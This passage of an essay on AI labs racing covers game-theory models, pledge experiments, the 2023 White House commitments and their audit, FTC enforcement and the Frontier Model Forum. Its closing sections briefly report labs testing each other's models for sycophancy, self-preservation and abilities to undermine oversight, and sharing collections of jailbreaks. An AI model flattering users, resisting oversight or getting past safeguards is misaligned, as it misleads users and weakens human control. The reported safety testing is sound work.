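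But an unsafe player who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth 1.5(1 − p), and leaves the safe player with nothing. Safe play spreads through the population only if it earns more on average against an even mix of the two types. For that, 0.5 + 0 must exceed 1.5(1 − p) + 0.75(1 − p), which happens when p is above about 0.78. When p is between 0.33 and 0.78, the players would all do better if everyone played safe, but unsafe play spreads. Han and colleagues call this range the dilemma zone.

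They then let players commit to safety before the race. The commitment takes effect only if both players in a pair agree. There are five strategies:

| Strategy | Willing to commit? | Conduct in the race |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Yes | Safe if the other player also commits, otherwise unsafe |
| Enforcer | Yes | Like the signer, but punishes a partner who breaks the commitment |
| Cheat | Yes | Always unsafe |
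| Careful outsider | No | Always safe |
| Open risk-taker | No | Always unsafe |

An enforcer punishes a cheat by reducing the cheat's speed, which also slows the enforcer. In the main examples, the cheat's speed falls from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the enforcer from 1 to 0.7, the enforcer still beats the cheat. If it slows the enforcer from 1 to 0, some cheats survive in the population.

Enforcers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, and careful outsiders take over as the risk rises. Enforcers do well because their commitment is in effect conditional: they also play unsafe against anyone who refuses to commit, so an open risk-taker gains no advantage over them. Han and colleagues compare this with a system that punishes all unsafe play, even by players who promised nothing. At a risk of 0.6, the option to commit leads to less unsafe play than that system does for most strengths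 and costs of punishment. By 0.75, most players are safe under either system.

When the risk of a setback is below 0.33, punishments that apply to everybody can stop players from taking risks that benefit them as a group. Han and colleagues regard this as over-regulation. When commitments are voluntary, the risk-takers don't make them. However, the model counts only the racers' own gains and losses. If a setback also harmed the public, safety would be worth having at risks below 0.33, and letting risk-takers opt out would be less attractive.

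The results are similar when an outside institution, rather than the other player, punishes cheats. In both versions, players are free not to sign, but those who sign and then cheat face a penalty. The pledges that OpenAI and Anthropic made from 2018 to 2023 had no such penalty, so the model supports contracts between labs more than pledges of that kind.

### If only one lab holds back

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, asks what restraint by one of several labs would achieve. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan assumes that three racing labs would put half their computing power into making models more capable, get through this period in 18 months and run a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. At the common pace that was best for them as a group, they would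 take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6 percent.

If only one lab adopts that pace, its two rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50 to 35 percent, and the risk falls to 57 percent. That drop is 27 percent of what a common rule would achieve. The lab gives up much of its chance at the prize for this reduction.

Gan also argues that a voluntary pledge by all three labs to keep the slow pace would not hold. A racing lab would accept another month of delay only if that month reduced the accumulated hazard by about 33 times as much as the labs would require as a group. But the labs in this model choose their pace once, so none of them can respond when another speeds up. The conclusion is a more detailed version of the single-round prisoner's dilemma, and it does not rule out the promises that Fudenberg and Koh found firms could keep when they can observe and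 respond to each other.

A pledge to do more safety research works better in the model, but the labs undo some of the benefit. If all three raise safety research from 5 to 25 percent of their computing power, each also raises capability research from 50 to 75 percent, and the risk falls from 75 to 54 percent. Under a common rule on pace, the same amount of safety research would lower the risk to 4 percent. A promise about testing or safety research may therefore need an accompanying promise about speed. With the same settings, the risk also rises with the number of labs, from 53 percent for two to 81 percent for four.

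### What people do with promises

People don't always play as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, whose game appeared earlier as an example of a Deadlock, had pairs of participants race under one of three levels of maximum risk. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when this maximum was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that their general attitude to risk would affect how they played, but the data supported neither prediction.

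The researchers then looked for other patterns among 338 participants. The odds that a player chose the unsafe option were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who had fallen behind were also more likely to choose it. A player who finished behind did not face the setback, so unsafe play could hurt a losing player only if it closed the gap. The weak teams in *Racing to the Precipice* take more risk for much the same reason. Because the researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, the evidence is weaker than a successful prediction would have been. Still, a reciprocal pledge relies on behaviour like matching the opponent's last move.

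The players in that race made no promises. In other experiments, people could talk before or during a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 results and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation (1.01). This is a large effect, although in theory non-binding talk should not help in a single-round dilemma. The effect was 1.21 for face-to-face discussion and only 0.46 for written messages. A later and much larger review, *Institutions and cooperation*, found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation more than the other features it examined.

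Conversation lets people persuade each other and judge whether the others mean what they say, which a formal pledge may not allow. Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, tested a procedure closer to a public pledge, modelled on the Paris climate agreement. They put 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 black chips worth €0.10 each and 15 red chips worth €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed 50 chips or fewer, each member lost €20. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero when the group contributed all 100.

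Once the group had passed 50 chips, each additional red chip cut the chance of the loss by two percentage points, which was worth €0.40 to each member. With the €0.05 payment, the contributor got back €0.45 for a chip worth €1, while the group gained €2.25 in total. This made the game a prisoner's dilemma. The students first chose a group target, then pledged an amount, and finally contributed in two stages. Neither the target nor the pledge was binding. In three of the four versions, they also graded each other's behaviour, either after the pledges, between the two contribution stages, or at the end.

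In every version, pledges fell short of the target and contributions fell short of the pledges. Grading raised pledges, although the evidence for this was weak in some versions. It had no clear effect on contributions. Contributions rose most when students knew that the grades would come at the end. They were 19 percent higher than without grading, and the average chance of the loss fell from 84 to 62 percent. Even this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.112).

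The pledges were still informative. Students who expected one more chip from each of the others contributed about 0.77 more themselves, and they expected more when the others had pledged more. This is how a promise would work in an assurance game. Low pledges reliably predicted low contributions, but high pledges did not guarantee high ones. The six least successful groups had pledged about 75 chips on average, and none of them contributed more than 50. These groups had an average of 1.66 members who gave five chips or fewer in the first stage, compared with 0.09 in the eleven most successful groups. The other members of the least successful groups responded by giving less in the second stage.

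### From students to companies

Five is close to the number of leading AI labs, so the group size is realistic. A slightly larger group might not do worse. In Balliet's review, communication helped more in larger groups, while *Institutions and cooperation* reports inconsistent effects of group size. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026), language models played the AI race game in groups of three to five, and unsafe play did not rise steadily with group size. But the models often failed to track the state of the game, so their choices are a poor guide to what companies would do.

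A more important difference is that players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment saw exactly what each member of their group had pledged and given, while labs see little of each other's safety work. Labs' promises are also harder to compare than pledges to give a number of chips. If students fell short of their pledges even when everyone could see what they gave, labs may fall further short.

The students also had much less at stake than AI labs do. No student could earn more than €38.50, and even one who had pledged every chip could save at most €14.50 by breaking the pledge. Multiplying both the profits and the dangers by a thousand would leave the game's equilibria unchanged, but guilt or embarrassment about breaking a promise would probably not grow as much, so it would matter less. The large effect of talking in laboratory games may depend on such feelings, and a company with billions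 at stake may be much less sensitive to them.

However, the students knew each other only by letters and played the real game once. Labs know their rivals and expect to deal with them again, and customers, staff and journalists can remember a broken promise. A bad grade from an anonymous student has no such consequences, so public review might influence labs more than it influenced the students. But most pledges between labs are written statements, the weaker form of communication in Balliet's results. Executives could talk in person, within the limits of antitrust law.

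Finally, the students who made promises in the experiments decided only minutes later whether to keep them. A company may replace its chief executive, its board or most of its researchers between making a promise and having to keep it. The new leaders may feel no personal obligation, and rivals may trust them less even if the written policy stays the same. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of firms that may never stop, a small loss of trust can remove the equilibrium in which both firms stop at once. Staff turnover can also strengthen a promise, if the promise attracts new people to the lab. They would learn of a breach before outsiders did, and they could object or leave.

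## The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023, senior officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed at the White House to eight commitments. The text is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). On 12 September, Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI agreed to a slightly different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023). A lab could now read in a single document what its main American rivals had promised, though it could learn much less about whether they were keeping those promises.

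| Subject | What the companies promised | What a rival could see |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | To have staff and outside experts test for dangers such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, self-copying and bias | Whether a company describes such tests |
| Information sharing | To work toward sharing information about risks, and to set up or join a forum | Whether a company belongs to a forum |
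| Weight security | To guard unreleased model weights against theft and insiders | Almost nothing, unless the weights leak |
| Outside reports of faults | To offer bounties or prizes, or add AI to an existing bug bounty | Whether the scheme exists |
| Marking AI content | To develop watermarks or similar labels for AI-made sound and images | Whether the output carries a mark |
| Public reporting | To publish a report on each significant new model | Whether the report exists and what it covers |
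| Research on harms to society | To prioritise work on bias, privacy and similar problems | Little that would count as a breach |
| Society's greatest challenges | To support AI for problems such as cancer and climate change | Little that would count as a breach |

### Which models, and for how long

The July commitments that concern particular models apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The White House gave GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. Kahn (2023) pointed out in *There may be less to Meta’s White House A.I. pledge* that the pledge therefore did nothing about misuse of systems already on the market. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted that systems narrower than GPT-4 also seemed to fall outside the pledge.

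It is unclear whether this frontier moves. If "current" means July 2023, the pledge covers every later model stronger than GPT-4. If it means the day of release, the pledge covers only a model that beats everything then available. Suppose the best public model scores 100 on some measure of capability, and a lab whose best model scores 80 releases one that scores 95. With a moving frontier, the pledge would not require the lab to test the new model or publish a report on it. But in *Racing to the Precipice*, the weaker team takes more risk, so a moving frontier would exempt the labs with the most reason to skimp on safety.

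The September version instead covers models more powerful than "the current most advanced model produced by the company". This includes a new model that scores 95 from a lab whose previous best scored 80. It still leaves out a cheaper model that scores 90 from a lab whose best model scores 100, even if far more people use the cheaper one. Neither version defines overall power, and the White House's September documents leave it unclear whether the new scope also applies to the first seven companies.

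The September signatories also got more flexibility. They agreed to pay attention to the listed dangers "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case", and to test and share information in ways consistent with their contracts. Some flexibility made sense, since Adobe and Salesforce are in a different business from OpenAI. But each company can judge for itself which dangers are relevant and choose which contracts to sign.

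The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, but the companies did not say which government's regulations would count. A company that sells in Europe could argue that the EU's AI Act ended its promise, while a rival could argue that only American federal law would. The companies also did not say whether a law on testing would end the whole pledge or only the promise to test. A lab might therefore stop complying because it believes the pledge has expired, and its rivals might see this as cheating.

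### What a rival could check

The promise to publish reports is the easiest to check. When a model comes out, a rival can see whether there is a report and whether it covers what the companies agreed to include: safety evaluations, the model's significant limitations, its effects on fairness and bias, and the results of adversarial testing. But the companies set no deadline, so a lab that releases a model in March can publish its report in June and still say it kept its promise. A lab can also leave out findings about dangerous capabilities if it thinks publishing them would be irresponsible. This exception is reasonable, but a rival cannot easily tell whether a lab withheld findings for that reason or to evade its commitment.

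Bounties are also easy to check, because a company has to advertise a bounty for it to work. The companies did not specify how much to pay or which faults to include, so a company could keep the promise with a token scheme.

A rival can check for watermarks by generating some images with a company's system. But the promise covers only systems introduced after the company has developed its watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one, so a company could put off watermarking indefinitely. Ee and O'Brien observed that the promise also doesn't cover text.

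Red-teaming happens inside the company, so rivals mostly learn about it from the reports. They can tell if a company has left out cybersecurity altogether, but they can't easily tell whether ten experts spent a month on it or two spent an afternoon. The White House promised that independent experts would do part of the testing. Kahn asked who they would be, who would judge their independence and which tests they would run, but the text of the commitments doesn't specify any of this.

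The companies promised to "work toward" information sharing. They must set up or join a forum that "can facilitate" exchanges about new capabilities and threats. Anyone can verify that a company has joined, but one that joins and then shares nothing has arguably kept its promise. Rivals are unusually well placed to notice this silence, since they should receive the information, but they can't tell whether a silent company has found nothing or is hiding something. Companies may also have had legal reasons to share little, although Ee and O'Brien thought the White House's endorsement might ease worries about antitrust law.

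The commitment on weight security is more precisely worded, but compliance is much harder to observe. The companies agreed to limit access to model weights to staff whose jobs require it, to run an insider threat programme, and to keep the weights in a suitably secure environment. An inspector could check each of these but a rival cannot, and a company that described its defences in detail would help thieves. Each company also partly sets its own standard, because its insider threat programme only has to match the protection it gives its other valuable secrets.

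A leak of model weights would be visible, but it would not prove that a company had broken its pledge. The companies promised to invest in safeguards, and good safeguards sometimes fail. Kahn recalled that the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model had leaked online and wrote that a repeat would clearly violate the pledge, but this seems too strong. A careless lab may also go for years without a theft. The pledge lets companies publish their weights on purpose, as Meta did with LLaMA 2, because it covers only "proprietary and unreleased" weights.

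The last two commitments are so broad that a breach is hard to imagine. The companies "commit generally" to empowering their trust and safety teams, advancing privacy and protecting children, among other things. Almost any large technology company does something in each of these areas.

### Nothing about speed

None of the eight commitments limits how capable a model can be, sets a deadline or requires a company to wait. The White House wrote that companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them, but the commitments do not define "safe". Ee and O'Brien noticed that the commitments also do not connect red-teaming results to the decision to release. The companies did not promise to brief senior managers on the results before that decision, or to let outsiders test the final version rather than an earlier one. A lab could find a serious danger, describe it in its report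 and release the model the same day without breaking any of the commitments.

This limits what the pledge could do about a safety race. A lab falls behind mainly by spending time on precautions while its rivals don't, and the pledge requires very little time, so it was fairly easy to keep. Kahn noted that the companies were already doing some of what they promised, such as publishing their models' capabilities and limitations. But a promise that hardly slows a lab also gives its rivals little reason to slow down. In Gan's model, when all labs do more safety research, they also put more computing power into capabilities, which partly undoes the benefit. Nothing in the 2023 text discourages this. The companies even promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" for society's benefit.

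### Scoring the companies

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored sixteen companies, the fifteen that signed on in 2023 and Apple, which joined in July 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on an excerpt from the text. They split the commitment on model weight security into three indicators, covering secure storage, insider threats and restricted access.

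A company earned a point if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, showed that it had done what the indicator describes. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, and the whole team discussed the cases where they differed.

The two scorers, who used the same method and had no stake in the answer, initially agreed 75.6 percent of the time. Wang and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording. Rival companies would probably disagree more often, since each has an interest in excusing itself and suspecting the others.

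The average company scored 53 percent. These are the percentages for the six highest scorers:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Microsoft | Meta | Amazon | Average of all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 100 | 100 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 33 | 35 |
| Information sharing | 100 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 53 |
| Weight security | 67 | 67 | 33 | 67 | 0 | 33 | 23 |
| Outside reports of faults | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 34 |
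| Marking AI content | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92 |
| Public reporting | 71 | 100 | 86 | 71 | 71 | 86 | 64 |
| Research on harms to society | 75 | 50 | 100 | 75 | 75 | 75 | 55 |
| Society's greatest challenges | 67 | 0 | 67 | 67 | 67 | 33 | 35 |
| **All 30 indicators** | **83** | **80** | **77** | **73** | **67** | **67** | **53** |

The other ten ranged from 53 percent for IBM to 13 percent for Apple. Model weight security had the lowest average score. Wang and colleagues report it as 17 percent in one place and 23 percent in another, because they count Palantir as 0 in the first figure and 100 in the second. Most companies published nothing that earned a point for it. Among the six in the table, only Anthropic disclosed an insider risk programme.

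The average for marking AI content is high partly because the researchers gave full scores to the half of the companies that made no audio or image models and so had nothing to mark. Four of the 30 indicators concern this commitment, so such a company could get 13 percentage points of its total without doing anything. The eight companies that did make such models still averaged 84 percent, higher than the average for any other commitment.

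All sixteen companies reported what their models could do, but only five (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. This difference matters more for a safety race than the overall scores, which obscure it. Companies have a commercial reason to publish capabilities, as Wang and colleagues remark. They have less reason to publish the results of safety tests, where a rival would look for signs of haste.

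Information sharing has a similar gap. Every company got a point for belonging to a forum because all of them had joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute, a government body. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the institute examine their models directly.

### What the scores measure

A low score may only mean that a company did not disclose what it had done. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish anything about how they kept their commitments. Meta scored 0 for weight security, but its security may still have been excellent. A high score can also mislead, because the researchers gave credit for a helpful step even if the company's other conduct worked against the same goal. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with two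 child safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

Measuring public disclosure is still useful for studying coordination between rivals, because a lab deciding whether to trust a competitor has to rely largely on the same public documents, plus whatever it hears from staff and customers. If the researchers went through hundreds of documents and could not tell whether a lab had kept a promise, a rival probably could not either.

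The audit was also slow, appearing two years after the first companies signed. If a round of competition lasts three months, as in the earlier example, a lab that relied on such an audit would notice a breach about eight rounds late. With the original payoffs, a lab would then have to give the next round a weight of at least 0.92 for the promise to be worth keeping, compared with 0.5 if rivals notice a breach after one round.

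The pledge's effect is even harder to determine. The audit contains no scores from before July 2023, so a company that had long run a bug bounty gets the same credit as one that started its bounty because of the pledge. The audit also has no comparison group of labs that did not sign. Wang and colleagues found that the July signatories averaged 69 percent and the September ones 45 percent, but they suspect this is because the first group's business fitted the commitments better. xAI and Mistral might be a useful comparison, since they joined the pledges made at the Seoul AI summit in 2024 but are not among the White House's sixteen signatories.

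The companies' own accounts are not enough to show whether they kept their commitments. Meta said it had met the information-sharing commitment by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce cited a bug bounty without saying that it covered the company's AI systems. Wang and colleagues preferred a web page on which Anthropic lists each of its commitments beside what it has done. Such a page gives rivals and journalists specific statements to challenge, though it does not prove that the company did what it lists.

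### Customers, staff and government contracts

The commitments set no penalty for breaking them, so they could deter a breach only if the signatories expected some other consequence. Kahn thought the government could do little more than shame them in public. Shaming a company requires somebody to notice the breach and explain it, which is easy when a promised report is missing and very hard when safeguards against insider threats are weak. If the promise was vague, the company can also plausibly claim to have kept it.

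Employees see much that rivals and journalists can't, such as who can copy the model weights and whether a manager cut testing short. In Amodei's account of leading by example, job candidates reward a lab for practices it is known for, and they could presumably also punish one for breaking a promise. But the companies did not agree to protect staff who report a breach. The people most likely to object may also have little power. Wang and colleagues found evidence that trust and safety teams had enough resources or authority at only two companies, Google and Inflection.

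The government could also have used its buying power to enforce the commitments. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) said that guidance on how federal agencies buy and use AI would follow soon, but it did not say that companies would lose contracts if they broke their commitments. Such a condition would have given each lab a reason to keep its word whatever its rivals did, and would have let the government ask for proof of compliance before paying.

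### Could the FTC punish a broken pledge?

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, can act against deceptive business practices under Section 5 of the FTC Act. Soon after the July announcement, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) that the commitments had no enforcement mechanism of their own, but that breaking them could expose a company to FTC action under Section 5.

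*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t “Just Voluntary”* (2023) argues that a company that breaks a promise to consumers may have deceived them, whether it made the promise in a contract, a blog post or a speech. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow Safe Harbor and Privacy Shield, two voluntary programmes for transferring personal data from Europe. It had also challenged false claims to follow the advertising industry's own rules. Loose wording is not a complete defence, because the FTC considers the overall impression a statement leaves on an ordinary consumer.

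In January 2024, the FTC similarly warned AI companies that provide models to other businesses that they must keep their commitments "regardless of how or where the commitment was made", as MediaPost's *FTC Warns AI Companies To Keep Privacy Promises* reported. However, that warning concerned privacy and confidentiality, according to Crowell & Moring's *Need A Reminder About AI Privacy Compliance?* (2024).

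A safety pledge is a harder case. Deception requires a material statement or omission that is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* explains that the FTC restated this test for AI products in a draft policy of July 2026. People who sign up for a chatbot may care whether the company protects private conversations, but it is less obvious that they chose the chatbot because of how the company guards its unreleased weights. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft did repeat or explain the commitments on their own websites, which makes it easier to treat them as statements to customers. The FTC would still have to show that a company failed to "prioritise" what it said it would.

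The FTC can compel a company to hand over documents that its rivals can't see. It had already used this power on OpenAI by July 2023, when a leak revealed the investigation mentioned in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't "Just Voluntary"*. On 30 September 2026, the agency confirmed that it had opened an investigation that summer into Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Two weeks later, it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards and marketing, as Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop*. These demands can lead to a lawsuit.

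The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against any company for breaking the 2023 commitments. The closest suits come from states, which have almost the same powers over deceptive statements. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, alleging that they had concealed serious risks and misled the public. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* calls it the first such suit by a state. A group of states followed in October, and OpenAI responded that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). California sued in November over what its attorney general called deceptive safety claims, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

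None of these suits is known to rest on the White House pledge. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* quotes two of the statements at issue in Florida: OpenAI's claim on its website that safety is core to its mission, and an advertisement assuring parents that ChatGPT has always-on protections for teenagers. If a court finds such statements deceptive, it will be easier to argue that a broken safety pledge is deceptive too. But the advertisement promises parents a specific feature of a product they can use, and most of the 2023 commitments make no such promise.

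The threat also depends on who runs the government. In July 2025 the Trump administration told the FTC to review its investigations and past orders for anything that unduly burdened AI innovation, according to *The FTC Enters New Chapter in its Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Krawiec, Vieira and colleagues, 2026). By February 2026 the agency had narrowed its AI enforcement but was still pursuing false claims about what AI products could do. A few months later it was investigating the two best-known labs. A company that made a promise in 2023 could hardly have predicted these changes.

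Such uncertainty weakens a penalty. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a fine worth 2 is enough to stop a lab from hurrying while its rival is careful. If the lab thinks it has only a one-in-ten chance of having to pay, the fine must be worth 20, four times the lab's total payoff from being the only one to hurry.

Enforcing pledges as consumer promises may also discourage companies from making them. A lab that promised nothing about its weights cannot have deceived anyone with such a promise, so the safest course is to promise less or more vaguely. The White House signatories also had no agreed response to a lab that stayed out, unlike the players who commit in Han and colleagues' model.

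### A common baseline and a first step

In *Three Reasons the White House AI Commitments Are a Game Changer*, Nonnecke (2023) granted that the commitments were easy to criticise but thought they might be the strongest steps possible in a country where party politics often blocks AI laws. She expected the promised tests and reports to produce documents that the FTC could use as evidence. She also expected secretive companies with similar problems to make faster progress if they shared what they learned.

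Her most distinctive argument is that voluntary disclosure avoids a free-speech objection that a legal requirement might face. A federal court had struck down a Maryland law that made online platforms publish information about political advertisements, ruling that it compelled them to speak. A law that forced AI companies to open their data and models might meet the same objection. Avoiding it is a real advantage for reports and outside research, but matters less for a rule that a lab must finish certain tests before release, which would regulate what the lab does more than what it says.

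Nonnecke also overstated what the companies had promised when she wrote that they would invest in tools giving auditors and researchers access to data and models. The only such tools in the text of the commitments are for checking whether a company's system made a particular piece of content. The bounties do invite outsiders to report faults, but half of the sixteen companies scored 0 on that commitment in the audit.

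The commitments made the companies easier to compare, because journalists and researchers could hold them all to the same list. A year after the July announcement, Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories what they had done, and six replied. She found progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing and public reporting, according to a summary by Wang and colleagues.

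A baseline helps labs coordinate only if each can see that the others meet it. At the end of 2024, Microsoft and Amazon had public evidence for one of the three red-teaming indicators, while OpenAI and Anthropic had it for all three. Microsoft may well have tested as thoroughly as the others, but its rivals had less reason to believe it had. Neither Nonnecke nor Wang and colleagues give an example of a company that took a precaution because its competitors had promised to do the same.

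The White House called the commitments "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations" and, in September 2023, a bridge to government action. Ee and O'Brien asked whether they would become a building block for regulation or an obstacle to it. They looked like a building block at first, since President Biden soon issued an executive order that placed some mandatory requirements on AI companies. The next administration rescinded the order, while the voluntary commitments remained. In September 2026, the White House again wanted safety promises from the labs and obtained another voluntary accord.

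## The Frontier Model Forum and testing between labs

In the White House commitments, the companies promised to set up or join a forum for sharing information about risks. That same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association. Amazon and Meta joined later. Each of the six has one seat on the board, according to the forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), and their fees pay for its work. Its operating revenue in the 2025 financial year was $3 million, or half a million dollars per member on average. Elon Musk's xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

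To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must also have a safety review process that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", according to the Forum's *Membership* page. A company can meet this condition without ever delaying a model.

### What the members agreed to share

The members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, twenty months after the Forum's launch. The Forum had spent about a year settling its scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, as it explained in *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The agreement covers three kinds of information:

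- Weaknesses in models, such as poisoned training data or jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).
- Threats, such as signs that somebody is trying to steal or tamper with a model.
- Dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Without this restriction, a lab that described a dangerous capability might be giving its rivals free research. But the lab can hardly check how a rival's researchers use an idea once they have read it.

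In its *Progress Update* of February 2026, the Forum reported that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, safety protocols and collections of jailbreaks, and that this had helped them improve their models' safety. It did not say how much each member had contributed, so one company may have supplied most of the material while another only read it.

The Forum appears to have little power over a member that shares nothing. The Forum describes the agreement as voluntary and as enabling members to share, so a member that doesn't share may not be breaking it. The membership criteria require companies to take part in the Forum's activities and to fund it for at least three years, but they list no penalty for failing to share. Any decision to punish a member would presumably go to a board made up of that member and its five competitors. The agreement might contain stricter terms, but its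 full text is not public, as a commenter pointed out in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*.

The other members could respond by telling the silent company less. That is difficult if members pool their warnings, because withholding a warning from one company may mean withholding it from all. They could exchange warnings in pairs instead, but would lose some of the benefit of a forum.

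In its 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes information sharing from incident reporting, in which a company has to notify an authority, usually by law, when a defined event occurs. A lab that had to report any theft of model weights within three days, for example, would clearly be in breach if it missed the deadline. Information sharing has no such trigger. The Forum warns against requiring companies to report to a regulator whatever they share with each other, because they would then share less. That seems right. But keeping the two separate also makes it hard to challenge a company that stays silent, even though it makes it easy for companies to be candid.

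### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, according to Technology Magazine's *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?* Both companies temporarily relaxed some external safeguards for the tests, which gave each a closer look at its rival's models than an ordinary customer would get.

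The companies looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), self-preservation, whistleblowing, support for misuse, and abilities that could undermine safety tests or human oversight, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*. Each published its results in its own blog post. VentureBeat's *OpenAI, Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both found that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, resisted jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were open to misuse. The models that resisted came from both companies.

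A rival lab can be a good inspector because it has the necessary expertise and equipment, and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. But it also has a reason to exaggerate them, and two labs that inspect each other may both hold back criticism for fear of what the other will publish. Publishing separately helps a little, since readers can compare the two reports.

All six models were already public, so each company was giving its rival better access to something the rival could already use. The companies probably left out unreleased models because sharing one would have revealed its owner's progress and perhaps its planned launch date, and the rival might have sped up in response, as in Ding's model. Testing also takes time, so the owner of an unreleased model might have to delay its release until the rival had finished.

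Leaving out unreleased models makes the exercise less useful for checking a pledge to test before release. A test after release examines only the model, so it can't reliably show how carefully the lab tested it. A lab that rushed its testing may still have released a sound model, and a careful lab may have missed a fault. Even if the rival finds a fault and can trace it to rushed testing, customers already have the model.

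### A common interest in stopping copies

By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about adversarial distillation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. It has many legitimate uses, but the three companies were trying to detect Chinese competitors that used it to copy their models in breach of the labs' terms of service. US authorities estimated that this copying cost American labs billions of dollars a year in revenue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

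In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a House subcommittee that distillation is also a safety problem. He argued that a distilled copy acquires the original model's capabilities but not its safeguards, and that anyone can misuse the copy if its makers release it openly. This argument is reasonable, but the companies would have had a strong commercial reason to cooperate without it.

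Meserole also asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. So although all the companies wanted to exchange information and had spent a year on the legal arrangements, they were unsure how much they could tell each other.

A lab's willingness to warn a rival depends on what the lab gains if the rival acts on the warning and on what information the warning reveals.

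| What a lab shares | What it may gain if rivals act on it | What it may give away |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of a distillation campaign | Fewer cheap copies, which would compete with its own models too | Details of its customers and defences |
| A jailbreak | Less chance of an accident that brings regulation on every lab | A weakness in its own model |
| An attempted theft | A better chance of stopping a thief who may return | How well its security held up |
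| A dangerous capability | Rivals that test for the same danger | How advanced its model is |

Suppose sending a warning raises the receiving lab's payoff by 1 and lowers the sender's by 0.2. If protecting its rival also raises the sender's payoff by 0.5, the sender gains 0.3 overall by sending the warning, whatever the rival does. Warnings about distillation may work this way, since a copy of one lab's model takes business from all the labs.

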